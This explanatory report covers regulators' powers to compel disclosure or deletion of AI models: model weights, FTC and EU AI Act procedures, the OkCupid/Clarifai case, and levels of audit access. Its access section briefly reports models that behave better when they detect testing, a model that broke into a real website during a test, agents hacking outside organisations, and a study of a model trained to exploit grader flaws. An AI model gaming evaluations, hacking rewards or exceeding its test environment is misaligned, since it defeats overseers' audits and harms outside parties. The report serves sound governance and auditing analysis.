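# Can regulators compel the deletion or disclosure of AI models?

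## What a model consists of and what a regulator can order

Model deletion is the destruction of an artificial intelligence (AI) model on the order of a public authority. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, issued the first deletion order in 2019. The FTC and many lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after an older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up what they gained from the wrong. Disclosure orders, which require a company to answer questions, produce documents or open its systems to inspection, are older and milder. So far, regulators have mostly ordered the deletion of small models that companies built on data they had no right to use. Whether deletion or disclosure would work on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, depends on the law, on what a model is and on how easily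 people can copy it.

### From training data to weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are the model's weights. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, a slightly broader term that includes the weights. They train the network by repeatedly showing it an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained model is a set of files containing these numbers and a comparatively short program that computes with them, and anyone who has both can run it.

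The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, and needs far less computing power. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that engineers can compare versions and do not lose the whole run in a crash. A company that sells one model may well hold dozens of others that nobody outside the company has seen.

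A derived model is made from another model by further training, compression, merging with a third model, or training on the other model's outputs. In the last method, called distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate what a stronger "teacher" produces. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights, so a company can derive a model from one it never had a copy of. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

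Training data is not a separate, removable part of the finished model, because each example changed many weights and later examples changed the same weights again. In *AI Model Disgorgement*, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) conclude that developers of large models can hardly determine how any one piece of data affected the result, and that to "just delete the data" is no remedy. Erasing the dataset from a company's servers leaves the weights unchanged. The sure way to remove the data's influence is to retrain from scratch without it, which they call unviable if a developer must do it after every request. They add that a retrained model behaves differently enough from the old one to disrupt software built around the old one. They worked at Amazon's cloud business, which has an interest in avoiding retraining, but the technical point about entangled data does not depend on that. Methods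 that try to remove the influence without retraining are called machine unlearning.

Achille and colleagues use "disgorgement" for any removal of the data's effects, including methods that leave a working model behind, whereas the FTC uses it to mean that the model itself must be deleted.

### Serving a model and releasing its weights

A developer can let people use a model in two ways. The first is to keep the weights on machines it owns or rents and let customers send questions and receive answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The customer never receives the model, and the developer can monitor how people use it, refuse a customer, change the safeguards quickly or switch the service off.

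The other way is to publish the weights for download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Anyone can then run it on their own hardware, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and pass the result on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close it again. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights, so the point does not come from a competitor selling closed models. Once the weights are public, a regulator's order to the developer reaches only the developer's own copies and perhaps the download page, whereas an order to the developer of a closed model can reach the whole supply.

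A product also contains more than a model. In ChatGPT, for instance, OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A company can take such a product off the market and still keep every model in it.

### Two terabytes

The size of a model's files follows from a short sum. Multiply the number of parameters by the number of bits that store each one, and divide by eight to get bytes. Take a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each:

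1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes.

Developers often compress the weights by storing each number less precisely. At 4 bits, half a byte, the same model takes up 0.5 terabytes.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The weights come in a 4-bit format, as iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports, and 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is close to that, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Most of the gap probably comes from scaling factors that the format stores alongside the parameters, and from parts of the model that the developer left at higher precision.

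An ordinary portable drive holds two terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the uncompressed trillion-parameter model would take about four and a half hours to send, and the compressed one a little over an hour. Running a large model takes much more hardware than storing it. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. But a copy can stay on a disk or in a forgotten backup until somebody has the hardware to run it.

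Those two terabytes are very expensive to produce. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI, gives the same range for the most expensive single training run as of July 2026, roughly ten times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

The final training run is only part of what a developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs made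 up about 23% of such spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, though the margins of error are wide. Budgets have grown a good deal since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which presumably includes running its models for customers.

A company that has to destroy a model's weights loses the product of the final training run but keeps what its staff learned from the experiments. Based on the 2024 figures for OpenAI, rebuilding the model might cost about a tenth of the original research bill, if the company still has enough data it can lawfully use. The company would also lose the months that training takes and the income from those months. A rich company could survive this penalty, though it would be heavy.

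A company ordered to delete a model has an incentive to hide a copy, because one copy saves it the whole cost of rebuilding and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A regulator that takes a copy of the weights for inspection also creates a risk, because a single careless employee could permanently leak something worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The orders, from mild to severe

Regulators' possible orders form a rough scale. What separates them in practice is what the company can still do after it has obeyed.

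| Order | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| Answer questions | Everything it did before; the regulator now has its account in writing |
| Hand over documents | Everything it did before; the regulator can check that account against internal records |
| Allow testing | Go on selling the model while the regulator or its experts examine it |
| Hand over code or weights | Go on using its own copy, with a second copy now outside its control |
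| Restrict supply | Keep the model, use it internally and sell it within set limits |
| Withdraw from the market | Keep the model, use it internally and train successors from it |
| Recall | The same as after withdrawal, but it must also bring back copies it has already supplied |
| Delete the data | Keep and sell the model it trained on that data, but not train on the data again |
| Delete the model | Keep its staff, code and lawful data, and train a replacement |

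The ranking is approximate. Withdrawing a flagship product would hurt a company far more than deleting an old model that few customers use, and some developers would rather accept limits on sales than hand over their weights. Data deletion is near the bottom of the table because it is permanent, but on its own it may do the company almost no harm if training has finished. Withdrawal and recall can do serious commercial damage but leave the weights with the developer, and only model deletion requires the company to destroy them.

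Authorities can have two different grounds for ordering a company to delete a model. Data-based deletion responds to how the company got its training data, for instance by collecting children's information without their parents' consent. The argument for it is that the company should not keep what it gained through wrongdoing. Use-based deletion responds to the harm a model does in use, regardless of how it was made, and requires showing that nothing short of destroying the model would stop the harm.

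The European Union's AI Act contains much of this range of powers for general-purpose models. *Article 91* lets the European Commission request documentation and information. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model and request access to it, including to source code, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds model weights and the hosting infrastructure to the access it may seek. *Article 93* lets it request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but does not list deletion.

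Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reads the three articles as steps in an escalating sequence, enforceable since 2 August 2026. The statute uses the word "request", but refusal can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission skip steps and keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of an infringement, before it opens proceedings for a fine.

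The FTC uses general powers that Congress granted long before large models existed. Its main tool for investigating deceptive or unfair practices is the civil investigative demand, which requires the recipient to provide documents, answers or testimony and which a court can enforce.

### Agreed orders and contested ones

An order can result from a settlement or from a regulator's win, and its text may look the same either way. The FTC (2025) describes both routes in an overview of its powers. If the Commission has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it may issue a complaint. The company can settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability, accepts a final order and gives up its right to have a court review it. The Commission normally opens the agreement to public comment for thirty days and then decides whether to make it final. If it does, the resulting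 consent order binds the company, which owes a civil penalty for each violation.

If the company contests the complaint, an administrative law judge holds a hearing similar to a trial and recommends an order or a dismissal. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, which issued the complaint. The company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals, and the loser there can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Commission can also seek an injunction directly from a federal district court.

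A consent order is quicker than litigation, and a company may sign one for many reasons, such as avoiding legal fees or bad publicity, or no longer caring about the model. Its terms are therefore good evidence of what one company would accept, but weak evidence of what a judge would impose on a company that refused. If the Commission finds a practice unfair or deceptive in a litigated administrative case and issues a final order, it can also seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, but a settlement does not give it that power.

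In the EU's counterpart to the settlement, a provider whose model poses a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm) can offer commitments to reduce it. The Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the two sides cannot agree, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give access to the file before imposing a fine.

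### The regulator's tasks in order

A regulator who suspects that a company trained a model on unlawful data, or that a model is dangerous in use, usually knows very little about the model at first. The regulator starts by compelling documents, data and answers, then seeks access to the model itself if those are not enough. If deletion looks like the right remedy, the regulator has to find a legal power to order it, using earlier orders as a guide, and decide whether destruction fits the violation. The order has to cover checkpoints, backups and derived models, so the regulator needs an inventory of copies. The company may propose to remove the effect of the data and keep the model. After deletion, somebody has to check that the files are really gone. If millions of people already use a frontier model, restricting or stopping its supply may be more urgent. Where existing law gives no power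 to do that, legislators would have to design one before the next such model arrives.

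## Compelling documents, data and answers

An investigator first has to find out where the training data came from, which models the company trained on it, and who else has copies. Nearly all the evidence is in the company's contracts, emails and training logs, and in its engineers' memories. In the United States, the FTC can demand it through a civil investigative demand or an order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In the EU, the Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act, and national data protection authorities have older powers of their own.

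### Civil investigative demands

Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the FTC send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may have material relevant to a possible violation, including parties not suspected of it, such as a data broker that sold the training data, a cloud company that rents out the machines, or a former engineer. The FTC can ask for existing documents, physical objects, written answers, reports and oral testimony under oath. In each demand, it must state the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may violate, and describe any documents it wants clearly enough for the recipient to find them.

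Before FTC staff can send a compulsory demand, the Commission must pass a resolution authorising such demands for that type of investigation, and a commissioner must sign the demand itself. In November 2023 the Commission passed a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI, so staff investigating an AI company usually need only the signature.

A company that objects must first negotiate with the staff, usually about search terms, deadlines and whose files it must search. If that fails, it can petition the Commission to quash or limit the demand, within 20 days of receiving it or before the deadline for answering, whichever comes first. The Commission rules on these petitions itself and rarely grants them. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson refused a request by Media Matters, a media watchdog, to quash all of a May 2025 demand about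 possible advertising boycotts. Media Matters had also sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the demand because she thought the FTC had probably sent it in retaliation for the group's reporting. The FTC appealed. An AI developer that has publicly quarrelled with the government might try the same argument.

A company that ignores a demand owes no penalty at first, though destroying or falsifying documents can be a crime. The FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. Under a test the Supreme Court set in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the judge asks whether the investigation is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is definite enough, and whether the information is reasonably relevant. An objection about cost succeeds only if compliance would seriously disrupt the company's normal business. Agencies usually win, so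 a company that resists mostly gains time. If it still refuses after the court orders it to comply, it is in contempt and risks escalating fines.

The best-known demand to an AI developer is the FTC's 20-page demand to OpenAI, which the *Washington Post* published in July 2023. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether its models had harmed people by making false statements about them. It asked how OpenAI had obtained its training data (including what it had scraped from the internet or bought), how it trained and corrected its models, how it assessed risks before a release, and what had happened in a security incident that March. A regulator considering data-based deletion would need much the same information. By the end of 2025, the FTC had announced no charges.

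### Section 6(b) orders

Section 6(b) lets the FTC require companies to file special reports or answer specific questions in writing about their business, conduct and practices. It does not let the FTC take oral testimony. The FTC does not have to suspect anyone of wrongdoing to use this power, which it described in 2024 as one to conduct wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The agency can still open a case based on what it learns.

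A company that misses the deadline receives a notice of default and, 30 days later, starts to owe a daily penalty. Congress set the penalty at $100 in 1914, and adjustments for inflation have since raised it to several hundred dollars, which is too little to matter to a large AI company. The serious threats are a court order to comply and the criminal penalties for a wilfully false report.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies generally needs clearance from the White House budget office, after two rounds of public comment. The FTC therefore tends to pick nine or fewer for these studies. It sent orders to five companies in January 2024 about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, to eight in July 2024 about pricing, and to seven in September 2025 about companion chatbots.

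The seven companies in the chatbot study were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information users reveal in conversation. These questions concern a model's use more than its training. The answers could support a case for use-based deletion or, more realistically, for restrictions on the product.

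For its 2024 pricing study, the FTC sent orders to middlemen that sell pricing software to retailers. The orders covered four areas, including the products each firm offered and the data used in them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study*. In October 2026 the FTC announced orders to nine companies that set the prices, asking about their use of personal data in pricing and pay (FTC, 2026). They are airlines, retailers, and ride-sharing and delivery companies, and include Delta, Uber and Walmart. The Commission voted 2–0 for the study and gave the companies 45 days from receipt to respond, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (2026), so the answers are due in mid-December. Ride-sharing and delivery companies must document "the inputs, tools and procedures" they use to set prices and pay. A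 company would have to give similar details about a model it had trained on customer data.

Some of the nine companies have already responded publicly. Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data...*, quotes Delta as saying it has never used, tested or planned fares that target individual customers based on personal data. JetBlue also denied setting individual prices this way. The orders require the companies to support such denials with details, and let the FTC compare nine accounts of similar systems. The results may also inform policy, since the FTC had proposed an enforcement policy on personalised pricing in August. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited that proposal in a letter to the agency's chairman.

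A 6(b) study is thus a good way to learn how an industry works and whom to suspect. Once the regulator has a suspect, a civil investigative demand is better, because the regulator can use it to obtain internal emails and question engineers under oath.

### Requests under the AI Act

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act already requires it to keep, including a description of the model's architecture and training, the origin of the training data and, for models with systemic risk, the results of safety tests. It can also ask for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf,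 but the company remains responsible for the answer. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, and a panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to send a request.

Article 91 covers only the model's provider, so the Commission cannot use it to question the broker that supplied the data or the cloud company that stores the checkpoints. The FTC could question either of them with a civil investigative demand.

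The Commission first used the power in late August 2026, about three weeks after it became enforceable. It sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described two sets of questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law. For these questions, the Commission picked companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or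 had not answered its informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission wrote mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office and would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. Informal talks may well be quicker, but the fine for a false or incomplete answer applies to answers to a formal request under Article 91, so a regulator who intends to rely on an important fact should confirm it through such a request.

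Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company as much for failing to answer as for breaching the Act's main rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the 3% ceiling is €600 million. The Commission can also fine incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and it needs to show only negligence. A developer that forgets to mention a derived model could therefore be liable. Euractiv describes the Commission sending a second request before it fines a company for silence. Article 101 does not require this, so it is presumably a matter of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

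The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Under the implementing regulation it adopted in July 2026, each new information request restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years, so a company is unlikely to escape a fine through delay alone. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which build up for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it doesn't set a rate or expressly give the Commission the power to impose them. A company might therefore choose to pay the fine rather than answer.

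Articles 91 to 93 also give the Commission no power to search offices without warning. It has that power under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, but even an unannounced search does not guarantee answers. Sorainen (2026) reports that after an unannounced inspection of the shopping platform Temu in Ireland in December 2025, the Commission took the preliminary view that Temu had failed to cooperate actively and had not complied with several requests for information.

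Regulators also need staff to read the answers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* indicates how few the office has. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With more than 30 companies replying at once, a small team may struggle to notice what an answer leaves out.

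### Data protection authorities

If the training data contains personal data, as it does for almost any large language model, Europe's data protection authorities can investigate as well. Article 58(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them carry out audits, order an organisation to provide information, and obtain access to all the personal data and information they need. They can also enter premises and inspect equipment, subject to national rules of procedure. Refusing access can lead to a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million. If a company has an EU headquarters, that country's authority normally takes the lead. For many American technology companies, this is the Irish authority.

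| Power | Who has to answer | What it covers | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand | Anyone who may have relevant material | Documents, objects, written answers, testimony | None until a court orders compliance, then penalties for contempt |
| Section 6(b) order | Most businesses, in practice up to nine per study | Written reports and answers | A small daily penalty and a possible court order |
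| AI Act, Article 91 | Providers of general-purpose models | Required documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| GDPR, Article 58(1) | Organisations that process personal data | Information, personal data, premises, equipment | Up to 4% of turnover or €20 million |

### OkCupid and Clarifai

The FTC's investigation of the dating site OkCupid began with a demand for documents and ended with an AI company deleting its models. The deletion came more than eleven years after the transfer of the data.

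In September 2014 the chief executive of Clarifai, a facial-recognition start-up, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data, without a contract, payment or any limits on use. OkCupid's privacy policy at the time told users that it shared their information only with certain kinds of partners, and Clarifai was not one of them.

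The FTC nearly found out in November 2014, two months after the event, when it sent OkCupid a demand in an unrelated inquiry that included a question about sharing data with third parties. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Match Grp* (2023), the company replied that neither it nor its affiliates had shared users' personal information with outsiders unless it was aggregated or anonymised. The FTC had no means of knowing that this answer was doubtful, and the inquiry ended in 2015.

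In July 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Clarifai had used OkCupid photos to build its face database. That month Match Group, OkCupid's parent company, wrote to Clarifai demanding that it destroy any photos it had copied and any "derivative works" it had made from them. The FTC opened an investigation and sent Match a civil investigative demand in March 2020.

By the end of May, Match had handed over about 600 pages and seemed to think it was finished. FTC staff objected to its search terms and its choice of whose files to search, and asked for a privilege log, a list of the documents a company withholds as legally confidential, with reasons. Match's first log, in August 2020, had 62 entries, and its final one, in September 2021, had 271. In between, the FTC took testimony from current and former company employees. One dispute was over a company policy of treating every press question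 about privacy as a sign of coming litigation, which would make the internal discussion of how to answer the *Times* confidential preparation for a lawsuit.

In May 2022 the FTC asked the federal court in Washington to order the production of 136 documents. It accused Match of withholding "nearly every responsive internal communication" (quoted in National Law Review, 2022). Match responded with an emergency motion to seal the case, according to Biometric Update's *Match.com wants FTC court proceedings over users' biometric data privacy kept quiet*, and asked for permission to search for evidence that the FTC was acting in bad faith. The court refused both requests in May 2023 and left the question of privilege for later. The FTC eventually won. On 30 March 2026, six years after sending its demand, it announced that it had successfully enforced the demand and reached a settlement.

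The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids them to misrepresent how they handle OkCupid users' data and requires them to report on compliance. It has no deletion clause and imposes no duty on Clarifai. The case was the first privacy case of its kind under Chairman Andrew Ferguson. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order is lighter than many earlier ones, with no continuing privacy programme and no duty to notify users.

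The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything, and no published order applied to it. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. As reported, the certification to the FTC covered the data but not the models, so the only evidence that the models were deleted is the statement to Trahan's office. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that nobody outside the company knows whether derived models survive elsewhere.

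Clarifai's reasons for complying without an order are not public. It may have wanted to avoid an investigation of its own, and facial-recognition models from around 2014 were probably worth very little by 2026. A company would be much more reluctant to give up a current frontier model. The case is better evidence of how much time a regulator can lose in a dispute over documents. In six years, a developer could replace a model several times, and each replacement might be derived from the one under investigation. A regulator in that position should ask early for an inventory of models and an undertaking to preserve evidence, and should go to court well before the second year of correspondence.

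### Grounds for refusing

An AI developer's lawyers would probably first object that the demand covers trade secrets. What a training dataset contains and how it was cleaned are among developers' most closely guarded secrets. American law gives companies no general right to withhold trade secrets from an agency, but it restricts what the agency may do with them. The FTC Act, for example, forbids the FTC to publish trade secrets it obtains.

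The constitutional version of the argument comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had submitted research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved, and objected to the agency's power to disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. But it found a possible taking only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law expressly promised confidentiality. Data submitted later did not qualify, because Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for approval. Even where there was a taking, the remedy was compensation, so the company could not block the disclosure.

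A regulator is therefore fairly safe if it keeps the information confidential, but publishing it is riskier. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because publication would have destroyed the value of the recipes and the manufacturers got too little in return. The European Commission must also protect business secrets. When another company needs the file to defend itself, the implementing regulation lets only named lawyers and experts from outside that company see the unredacted documents.

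Companies can also object that disclosure to the public is compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The federal appeals court for the western states found that these reports would force X to express opinions on controversial subjects, and that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional. California later agreed not to enforce that part.

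Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, used both arguments against another California law, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers the datasets' sources, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. In March 2026 a federal district judge declined to suspend the law. The judge found that xAI had described its datasets too generally to show that the summary would reveal any trade secret, and had not shown that its speech claim was likely to succeed. The ruling was preliminary, and a developer with more specific evidence could do better. Neither argument is much of a defence against a confidential demand to know which datasets went into a model, because the answer is factual and goes to an investigator.

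The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches is an even weaker objection. An agency needs neither a warrant nor probable cause to demand business records, and under *Morton Salt* it may investigate just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. The company can have a judge review the demand before any penalty applies. A demand may still be too broad if it covers raw training data or users' conversations, which contain other people's secrets. The parties to a copyright case against OpenAI disputed this, and in late 2025 the court ordered the company to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A regulator could propose the same arrangement from the start.

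Companies sometimes object that answering would incriminate them. In the United States, corporations have no right against self-incrimination. In EU competition cases, the *Orkem* judgment of 1989 lets the Commission demand facts and existing documents but not force a company to admit an infringement. The Commission can ask which websites a developer scraped, but probably not whether the scraping was illegal.

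Privilege claims delayed the FTC more than any other objection in the Match case, and AI companies will use them too, since their lawyers often take part in decisions about training data. Privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and documents prepared for litigation. It does not protect the underlying facts. An engineer who told the company's lawyer that a dataset came from a pirate site can keep that conversation private but still has to answer when an investigator asks about the dataset's source. Investigators can therefore avoid many disputes about emails by using written questions and testimony. In EU competition investigations, communications with in-house lawyers have no protection, and the courts may well apply the same rule to the AI Act.

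A regulator also needs jurisdiction over the company. The National Law Review reports that a private lawsuit against Clarifai in Illinois failed because the company had only two customers in the state, who had brought it seven cents of revenue. The FTC can establish jurisdiction more easily because it can rely on a company's contacts with the United States as a whole. Section 20 lets the agency serve a demand abroad and have the federal court in Washington enforce it, as far as the Constitution allows. Foreign law may forbid the company to comply. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official permission. American courts can still order production, but they have little leverage over a company without staff, assets or customers in the United States.

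The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it who can supply documents, except for open-source models without systemic risk. It is less clear whether the Commission can ask about models that a company has not released. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It also reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it does not, a developer could refuse to answer questions about its most capable models until it releases them.

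In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and from what sources, whether it used the data for training and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

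## Getting access to the model itself

Documents and answers give the company's own account of its model. To check that account, a regulator has to test the model or look inside it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed AI developers about the access they give outsiders. The possible answers ranged from using the ordinary interface with its filters on to reading and changing the weights. A regulator has roughly four options: use the public product, query a version without safeguards, examine the model's internals on the company's premises, or take a copy.

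### What each level of access can establish

The cheapest way to test a model is to use the product as a customer would. Investigators need only a few accounts and good questions, and if they sign up under ordinary names, the company cannot prepare special answers for them. They also hold no company files that could leak. Such testing is a good way to prove that a model does something. For example, if a chatbot without web access recites a page from someone's medical file, that page was almost certainly in the training data.

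It is a poor way to prove that a model does not do something. Suppose investigators ask 10,000 questions and see no failure. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of tests:

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%.

A product that handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. The rule also assumes that the test questions resemble real use. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a rare phrase could pass any number of ordinary tests, and some models detect that they are being tested and behave better.

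Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a model can see that it fails but rarely why, and cannot use the stronger attacks that the weights make possible. They also want auditors to see the code, training data and internal test results. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues list outside access to models among the field's unsolved problems, and expect that better methods for testing through queries would make outside audits more thorough.

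The next level of access is querying a version of the model without safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and usually add filters around it. With both removed, investigators can see what the model could do for someone who got past them. They may also ask for the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which companies often hide from customers. Companies can provide this if they want to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

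The company can run the model on its own computers, but the regulator needs specialists, for example in biology or hacking, who can judge whether an answer is dangerous. These tests do not show how well the safeguards work in the finished product, or where the training data came from. They can also go wrong. OpenAI describes an outside test in which its models were supposed to attack a fictional website in a sealed environment. Someone had left the environment connected to the internet, the fictional site shared its name with a real one, and a model broke into the real site. Someone could also steal a login, but the company can cancel it.

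On the company's premises, investigators can go further and record the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can train a small detector on these numbers to flag, for example, when the model treats a situation as a test. They can also change the model's weights and see how its behaviour changes. This work requires specialist researchers, and there are few of them. Keeping the files in the building limits the risk of leaks.

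*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reports the most direct experiment on what this access adds. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of scoring well with the automated graders used in its training by exploiting their flaws. Then they asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The experiment had only four teams, and the successful ones benefited from searching the training data as well as from studying the weights. Nobody can yet read a large network's goals directly from its weights, so an inspection that finds nothing wrong does not prove that the model is safe.

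With a copy of the weights, a regulator can run any test at any time without the company watching, and it keeps the evidence if the company later alters or destroys its own version. The regulator needs engineers, a lot of hardware (at least 64 AI chips for a model like Kimi K3) and security that could keep out a foreign intelligence service, because the weights fit on a portable drive and a leak can't be undone. The copy does not show which other checkpoints exist, how the company monitors the model, or who supplied the data.

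A regulator considering data-based deletion may not need the weights, because the quickest way to learn whether a company trained on unlawful data is to look at the datasets and training logs. Access to the model matters more if the company has lost those records or the regulator suspects it falsified them.

### The AI Act's rules on access

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a warning from the panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

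The Commission can then request access to the model and its source code through an API or other technical means. Under the implementing regulation, it can also request access to the model's weights. The formalities are much the same as under Article 91, but the Commission must also give reasons, and any structured dialogue beforehand covers the provider's internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It will probably have to, since the AI Office began enforcement with 36 people, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

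The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access, but the Act gives it no power to enter the provider's premises and take the model files. Its best remaining threat is probably to restrict the model in the EU, on the ground that the provider has breached its general duty to cooperate.

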